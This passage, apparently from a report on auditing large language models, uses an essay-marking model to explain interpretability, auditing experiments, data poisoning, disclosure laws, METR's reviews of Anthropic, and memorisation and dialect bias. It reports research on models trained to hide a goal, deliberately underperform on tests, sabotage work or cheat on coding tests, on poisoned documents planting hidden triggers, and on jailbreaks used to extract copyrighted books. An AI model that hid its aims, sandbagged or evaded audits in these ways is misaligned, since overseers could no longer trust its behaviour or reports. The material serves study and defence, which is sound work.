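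In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six directions in the field, each with its own drawbacks. They list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems and say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. A teacher who has seen a tidy diagram of how a model marks essays may check fewer of its marks, even if such a diagram would be satisfying for only one essay in four.

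### Models built to be readable

Developers could also train models that are easier to interpret, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Many people have assumed that such models would have to be worse, and that the gap would widen as models grew. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs tested that assumption in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by building Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

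Their model has an extra stage just before its output, where it must express what it has computed as a sum of concepts. To train this stage, the team had software label millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and used another model to label over a trillion tokens of text. Designs of this kind usually also have an unlabelled channel for whatever the concepts don't cover.

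Because the last step is a sum, anyone can see exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible token. If such a model gave the token "4" a score of 2.6, for example, 1.2 might come from a concept for one-sided arguments, 0.5 from one for short paragraphs, and 0.9 from the unlabelled channel. An operator could also turn a concept down and see whether the mark changed.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept stage across a thousandfold range of computation. The stage made the models slightly less efficient, but this loss stayed about the same as they grew. By the team's own measures, larger models were also more interpretable. They predicted the concepts in a text more accurately, and more of each prediction came through labelled concepts. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained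 with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

This is probably the strongest evidence that size and readability can increase together, though it comes from the company that built the model and only covers models up to 8 billion parameters. It also applies mainly to the final stage. A transformer beneath the concepts determines whether an argument is one-sided, and the sum doesn't show how.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the mechanism itself by training small models in which nearly all the parameters were zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers could follow nearly every step one model took to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text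 in Python. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, which is far too much for a leading model.

A marking model built like Steerling would come closer to explaining the mark to the student who got a 4, because the concepts it reported would really have contributed to that mark. Someone would still have to check the labels. If the concept called "one-sided argument" also responded to dialect, the breakdown would still add up, but it would give the student the wrong reason.

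## What experiments with planted faults show about audits

People checking an explanation of why a model gave a particular mark usually have no known correct answer to compare it with. If auditors report that a marking model treats dialect fairly, the examining body can't look up whether they are right. Researchers address this problem by planting a fault themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it.

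An examining body could test its auditors this way with an open-weight model. It could train three copies to take a point off essays in dialect, leave two copies unchanged, and ask the auditors to identify which copies have the fault. The results would show how often the auditors catch this fault and how often they report it in a copy that doesn't have it.

### A model with a hidden aim

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. To do this, they trained the model on documents that described the aim, and then trained it not to reveal the aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart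 and colleagues, 2026). One successful method was to check which sparse autoencoder features were active.

AI agents can play such a game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas people can play only once because they then know the answer. In tests described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fix on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

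The agents needed both the interpretability tools and a way to search the training data by meaning instead of exact words. But the planted documents described the aim outright, which gave the search an advantage it wouldn't have with a natural fault. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this same game, so 42% may overstate their ability.

An examining body that already suspected unfairness to dialect would have an easier task, because it would know what to test for. Anthropic built another agent that writes tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many conversations it flagged.

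### Detection rates by tool and by model

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses about the fault. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

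| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: someone else writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
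| Honesty steering: adding a signal to the model's activity that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

The figures for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from versions in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. Honesty steering made the audits worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

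Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some faults. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features. With prefilling, it succeeded in 15. For another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder features clearly pointed to programming problems, but the agent still didn't work out what was wrong.

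How Sheshadri and colleagues planted a fault affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool it used. They trained some models on documents describing the fault and others on sample conversations displaying it, then trained all of them not to confess it, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method, but only 22.2% on those trained with conversations and the stronger method. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by about two percentage points.

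The best tools in the table only read a model's outputs, which fits poorly with an earlier argument about what auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. It called for auditors to have access to a model's internals (white-box access) and to its training data and documentation (outside-the-box access).

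The conflict is smaller than it looks. Text completion and prefilling require more control over a model than an ordinary chat window gives. The agent may also have used internal evidence poorly, since Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter that evidence heavily before it was useful. Casper and colleagues were partly concerned with how far an auditor can generalise from a limited set of inputs, and choosing prompts better reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

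### When some of the models are sound

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, and the agent had ten guesses at what it was. An exam board that hired such an agent to audit its marking model would receive ten suspicions and have to check each one. To measure false alarms, researchers also have to test the agent on models without planted faults.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a small team of auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the faulty models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, whose harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, looked suspicious. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models further, they had two right, compared with the average of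 2.5 expected from random guessing.

One team and five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The experiment did show, however, that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both faulty models. The same training sometimes improved sound models too, so it was better for removing the fault than for identifying which models had it.

Anthropic's own auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. They also included two models that weren't trained to sabotage. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours.

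The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but it lost these flags when it summarised and averaged thousands of conversations. A trial of a marking model can go wrong in the same way. If the model is within a point of the examiners on 95% of essays, that figure won't show that it gave 1 out of 6 to a handful of excellent ones, so somebody also has to read the essays where the model and the examiners disagreed most.

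### Small faults in a large corpus

Auditors who have the training data may hope to find a fault's cause by reading it. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data to plant a fault, which would make larger models harder to corrupt.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a fault. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The fault made a model write nonsense when its input contained a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant it, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is a smaller share of the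 training data for larger models because they are trained on more of it.

| Parameters | Approximate training corpus | Share taken up by the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that larger corpora are harder to check. If 250 documents were still enough in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up about one in five million documents. Someone reading documents at random, one a minute, would have to read nonstop for 29 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250.

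Testing the finished model might not help either. Suppose a marking model gave full marks to any essay containing a certain unusual phrase. A trial on 5,000 essays would look normal unless one of them contained the phrase.

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale. More elaborate faults may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar fault. But when they corrupted the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the effect again depended on the number of corrupted documents, not their share.

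### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Even a reader with unlimited time could miss some causes. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples at a time:

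1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model, which has never seen the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It now says "cat" more often.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having started as the same model. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from that starting point by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with Δ is therefore proportional to Δ·JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So the step either moves the student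 towards the teacher or has no overlap with that direction, whatever the data is about.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the parameters, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also varied with context, with one student model favouring wolves in 50% of answers when a question came with the same standing instruction as in training, and in 13% without any standing instruction.

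In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect when they trained every parameter of a small model, and found that the teacher and student needn't share a starting point. When the two were the same model, 97% of students ended up favouring the chosen animal more than any comparison model did, typically by 35 percentage points. The risk was much smaller, though still present, when they came from different model families: 14% of students did so, typically by 2.5 points.

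Part of the signal was just how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, the new lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in one family of models. A person could easily count the numbers, but the counts wouldn't suggest a preference for cats.

Models can pass on other traits in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a more skilled teacher, and that hidden triggers can also pass between models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a trait can pass through the scores a judge model gives, in some settings but not others. A developer that trained a new marking model on an old one's scores might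 therefore pass on a preference that no one could see in the essays or the marks.

Developers often train one model on another's output. In the last stage of DeepSeek's training, for example, one model learns to match the probabilities of several specialist models. Tang and colleagues found that similar training passed on preferences more consistently than training on lists of numbers did.

It would help auditors to know which model produced the data and what that model was like. Bender and colleagues asked for this kind of record, and here a line saying where the data came from could be more useful than reading all of it. Auditors can also examine the student model itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how to use the changes in a student's parameters to identify traits acquired this way, without seeing the data.

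### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A detection rate for planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as hard to find, and there are reasons to think many are harder. Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a model brief extra training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models made this way and found that the training left obvious traces. An AI agent could often tell what the extra training had been about by comparing a model's activity before and after it, even on unrelated text.

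Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same three quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in models by different methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. They then used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Its answers led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into one of the developer's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, the figure was 10.8%. All these models had about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

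Planted faults can also be harder to find than faults that arise by accident in training, because someone may have deliberately hidden them. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the people who made the models were trying to beat the auditors.

A more direct check is to try the tools on faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary models and then edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which suggests that the original names had misled it.

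Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a third tool that describes internal activity in words had all helped to find planted faults, but none of them improved these predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Planted faults can often be spotted because they appear as an idea unrelated to the conversation, such as submarines, but natural faults lack this clue.

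The examining body can edit an essay and mark it again, so it doesn't have to predict the edit's effect. Karvonen and colleagues' agent did this at a cost of about one or two dollars per investigation. Asking the marking model to predict its own reactions may add little, even after training it to do so. In their tests, a model trained to predict itself did no better than a different model trained on the same examples.

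If auditors find nothing, the model may still be faulty. Suppose the examining body thinks there is a 20% chance that its marking model has a serious hidden fault. Suppose also that its auditors would find such a fault 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, and never raise a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault to about 10%. If they would find it only 22% of the time, as with AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls to about 16%. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make a clean report even weaker evidence.

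## What developers disclose, and what outside reviewers can check

An exam board that asks whether a model was trained on its past papers may get no answer, either because the training corpus is so large that nobody has checked or because the developer knows and won't say. Better research methods can help in the first case, but in the second the developer must choose to disclose the answer or be required to by law.

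In 2021 Bender and colleagues worried mostly that nobody knew what was in the training data of large language models. Since then, Ai2 has shown that a developer can search trillions of tokens in seconds. Rare harmful pages remain hard to find, but developers already have, or could easily get, much of what outsiders want to know about a corpus.

### Datasheets and model cards

Three of the four people who wrote the 2021 paper had already helped design documents for sharing this kind of information. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements", which record whose language a dataset contains and why its creators chose it. The same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators fill in the datasheet by answering questions under seven headings.

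| Heading | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | What does it contain, what is missing, and does it identify groups of people? |
| Collection | How did the creators get the data, and did the people concerned know and consent? |
| Preprocessing | What did the creators clean, label or remove, and did they keep the original? |
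| Uses | What have people used the dataset for, and what should nobody use it for? |
| Distribution | Who can have a copy, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and answers questions? |

Most of these questions are no harder to answer for a trillion tokens than for a billion, because a developer knows which sites it crawled and whose text it bought. Questions about composition are the main exception, because a developer can only estimate whether a large web corpus includes anything confidential.

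Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a 2019 paper, describe the finished model. A card covers who made the model and when, its intended uses, the groups and conditions that might affect its performance, the measures and data used to test it, its training data, the results, ethical considerations, and any other warnings. It should break down the results by group and by combinations of groups. For a model that marks students' writing, the card might give separate error rates for girls, for second-language writers, and for girls who write in a second language.

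Many developers now publish model cards, but these may leave out information that outside reviewers need. The card for Kimi K3, for example, gives the size of the model's vocabulary but not the size of its training corpus.

### Scores for openness

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured how much companies disclose. Their latest report, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. Twenty of the questions are about training data. Their topics include the five largest sources of licensed text, the mix of languages, and how the developer pays people to write training examples.

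The team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For the six companies it had to research itself, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, it used AI agents to help find public information and checked the results by hand.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. The team rewrote the questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, says that several are now harder to satisfy. The team also added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, got the lowest score of 14. The new companies don't fully explain the fall, because OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example,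 gave figures for the computation and energy it used in training in 2024, but not in 2025.

Training data, computation and how people use the models were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that other companies are choosing not to disclose much of this. IBM's models are far smaller than the leading ones, but naming the five largest sources of licensed text doesn't get harder as a model grows. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about its data. Among companies with open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could describe bad practices openly and still score well.

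### Laws on training data

Wan and colleagues doubted that market forces would improve matters on many of these topics. Two laws now require some disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting on 2 August 2026.

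The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must list the large public datasets they used, state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and explain how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. If they collected text from the web themselves, they must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though the requirement is lower for small companies.

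The examining body could look for its own website in that list, but a site with a few hundred past papers would probably be too small to appear. Developers also have to give the size of the corpus only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top range, more than 10 trillion, includes both DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion and MiMo-V2.5's 48 trillion. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, completed the template for SmolLM3, a small model it trained on about 11 trillion tokens. So a developer can complete the template for a corpus of that size, at least when it consists mainly of public datasets.

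California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve points, including:

- the sources or owners of the data
- the number of items, which can be a range
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
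- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt. Early statements from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly described broad categories of training data, such as public web pages, licensed data and data from users, without identifying which parts of the web were used.

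xAI sued California in December 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, having found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The argument about trade secrets is revealing in its own way, since a company can't have a trade secret in something it doesn't know.

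### How much an auditor can see

Developers can also show an auditor information they don't publish. What the auditor can find depends on its access, and Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example with a marking model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Submit essays and compare the marks |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information | See that a "5" had a probability of 0.30 |
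| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model, but not copy its parameters | Suppress a signal for dialect and mark the essays again |
| White-box | Have full access, including the parameters | Do the same on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, documents or the developer's own test results | Search the corpus for past papers |

One argument against relying on black-box access is that auditors can't try every possible input. They have to guess which ones matter, and they may miss a fault that only a rare input triggers. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a marking service corrects spelling before the model sees an essay, an auditor who sees only the marks can't tell which part caused a problem.

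Test results can also mislead. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, perhaps because its errors cancel out on average. A developer that knows the test in advance can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying bias.

With access to the internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model further to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. The experiments with planted faults gave mixed support to the case for this access, since better prompts often helped auditors more than tools that read internal activity. The case for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, seems stronger for an examining body, because no number of trial essays can establish whether that data included its past papers.

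Developers worry that giving auditors wider access could let secrets or parameters leak. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface or in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence of safety if the auditor could only send prompts.

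### Auditing the developer, the model and the application

Auditors can hold someone responsible for a model without explaining how it works. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes using three kinds of audit together, partly because one company often trains a model and another turns it into a product. If a service that marks students' work treats them unfairly, each company can blame the other.

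A governance audit examines the developer. For a model that marks students' essays, the auditor might check whether the developer kept records of its data and acted on complaints. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release, for example to see whether it reveals private information. An application audit then examines the finished product, in this case the marking service used on real students' essays.

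The results of each audit inform the others. If the model audit shows that the model often misreads dialect, the application audit should include many essays in dialect. If those essays then get unfair marks, the next governance audit can examine why the developer released the model without a warning.

None of this requires anyone to explain the model's parameters, so the scheme is practical for models that nobody fully understands. But a developer can follow every procedure and still produce a model with a fault that nobody thought to test for. The scheme also leaves open who should do the audits and how to make companies act on the results. Mökander and colleagues define auditing as necessarily independent, and independence is difficult when the developer controls what the auditor can see and publish.

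### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's recent dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, show how this works in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight main claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. The report also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage.

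Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February. It raised the rating to "low" because of recent security incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version, which included material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

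The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples omitted from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

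It makes sense to put more weight on evidence about what a model can't do than on evidence about its aims. To show that a model has no hidden misalignment, a developer has to rule out faults the developer may never have seen, and the model may recognise when it is being tested. Evidence that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe can be reassuring even if its aims are unknown, though a model might also hide what it can do. This reassurance may not last as models improve. Anthropic's own list of its argument's limits includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

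Jurkovic and colleagues had a limited form of outside-the-box access. They could check whether the written evidence supported the conclusion. Because they used only the report, they couldn't independently confirm that the monitoring worked as described or that the test results were right.

Reviewers can still find errors by reading carefully. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

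METR has since had much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did, and to publish their conclusions.

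The first results came on 5 November. Anthropic had reported, with less confidence than before, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, the point at which it thought self-improving AI might become a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

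Readers can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still report its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

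In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thought that AI companies' safety claims were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Published evidence would let outside scientists form their own views, help companies copy methods that work, and expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they assess.

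A confidential audit of a marking model would have the same problem. The examining body might learn that the model was fair to students who write in dialect, but a student appealing against a grade of 4 could see only the auditor's verdict and would have to trust it.

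## Whether bias and memorised text grow with size

To find out whether size causes a harm, researchers need models that differ in size and little else. The closest they can usually get is a model family, a set of models of several sizes that one developer built to the same design, ideally with the same training text. If a harm rises steadily with size across the family, size is a likely cause. Comparing unrelated models can't settle the question, because they also differ in their training text and in the later training that teaches them how to behave.

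*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) measured how often 20 models from six families could continue passages from their training text word for word. Within a family, larger models generally did this more often. But the rate differed by up to 100 times between families. It was highest, at nearly 10%, for StarCoder, which had trained only on computer code, and lowest for the first OLMo models. Comparing a small StarCoder with a larger OLMo could therefore wrongly suggest that memorisation falls with size.

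Comparing models within a family doesn't fully isolate the effect of size either, since a developer may train its larger models on more text or tune them more carefully. The family comparisons below also stop at 72 billion parameters, about a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

### Memorised text

The best-known measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched exactly. Three things made a match more likely:

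- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, and reproduced heavily repeated ones much more often.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450.

Because a larger model might just be better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's matches came from memory.

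These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. The trend must also flatten eventually, because if it continued from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters, it would reach 100% at about 1.9 trillion, which is fewer parameters than Kimi K3 has.

Larger models may memorise more partly because they forget less. Training on new text tends to make a model forget what it has memorised, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that this effect weakened with size in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The trend may not hold for every model design. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, larger GPT-style models memorised more, but models with a separate network for processing the input didn't follow the pattern.

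A larger corpus lowers the rate of memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that, in small models, adding layers increased memorisation and adding training data reduced it. Chen and colleagues likewise found a lower rate in OLMo 3 than in OLMo 2 at the same sizes, and attributed this to OLMo 3's larger corpus. But the total amount of memorised text can still grow. If a corpus triples in size while the rate halves, the model memorises 50% more text.

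Larger models also memorise a different mix of text. Most of what the Pythia models memorised was code and other highly structured text, but ordinary prose rose from 5.5% of the memorised text in the 1-billion-parameter model to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model. This increase matters to people whose letters, posts or essays are in the training data.

### Books and private details

Averages can hide how much a model has memorised of a particular work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

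Luck can't explain why models reproduce these passages. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would reproduce a given 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model would reproduce it at least once in a thousand. They also tested Llama on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to that threshold.

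Smaller models generally memorised less, but training also mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. By a stricter measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of the Harry Potter book and Meta's first Llama, with 65 billion parameters, had memorised 25%, although both had trained on Books3.

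Commercial models have also memorised books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that some attempts to extract books from four of these models succeeded. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) got past the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The safeguards had stopped the models from outputting the text but had not removed it from them.

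Cooper and colleagues argue that a model containing most of a book might legally count as a copy of it, even if nobody extracts the text. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work. But the amount memorised varies so much between books that authors would find it hard to sue as a group.

A private detail that appears once online is much less likely to be memorised than a famous novel, but many people could still be affected. A model that memorised one in a thousand of the email addresses that Elazar and colleagues counted in English mC4 would contain about 200,000. An auditor without the training text would probably miss many of these, because models reproduce some memorised text only after a long, exact prompt. For an examining body, the material most likely to be memorised is sample answers copied onto many revision sites, rather than an essay that one student posted once.

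### Prejudice against dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives reason to doubt that a larger model would judge a student's writing in dialect more fairly. The researchers matched 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They then asked 12 models what a person who said each version tended to be like, and compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race.

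The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933. When asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more positive associations. Hofmann and colleagues called the prejudice against the dialect covert and the prejudice in direct answers overt.

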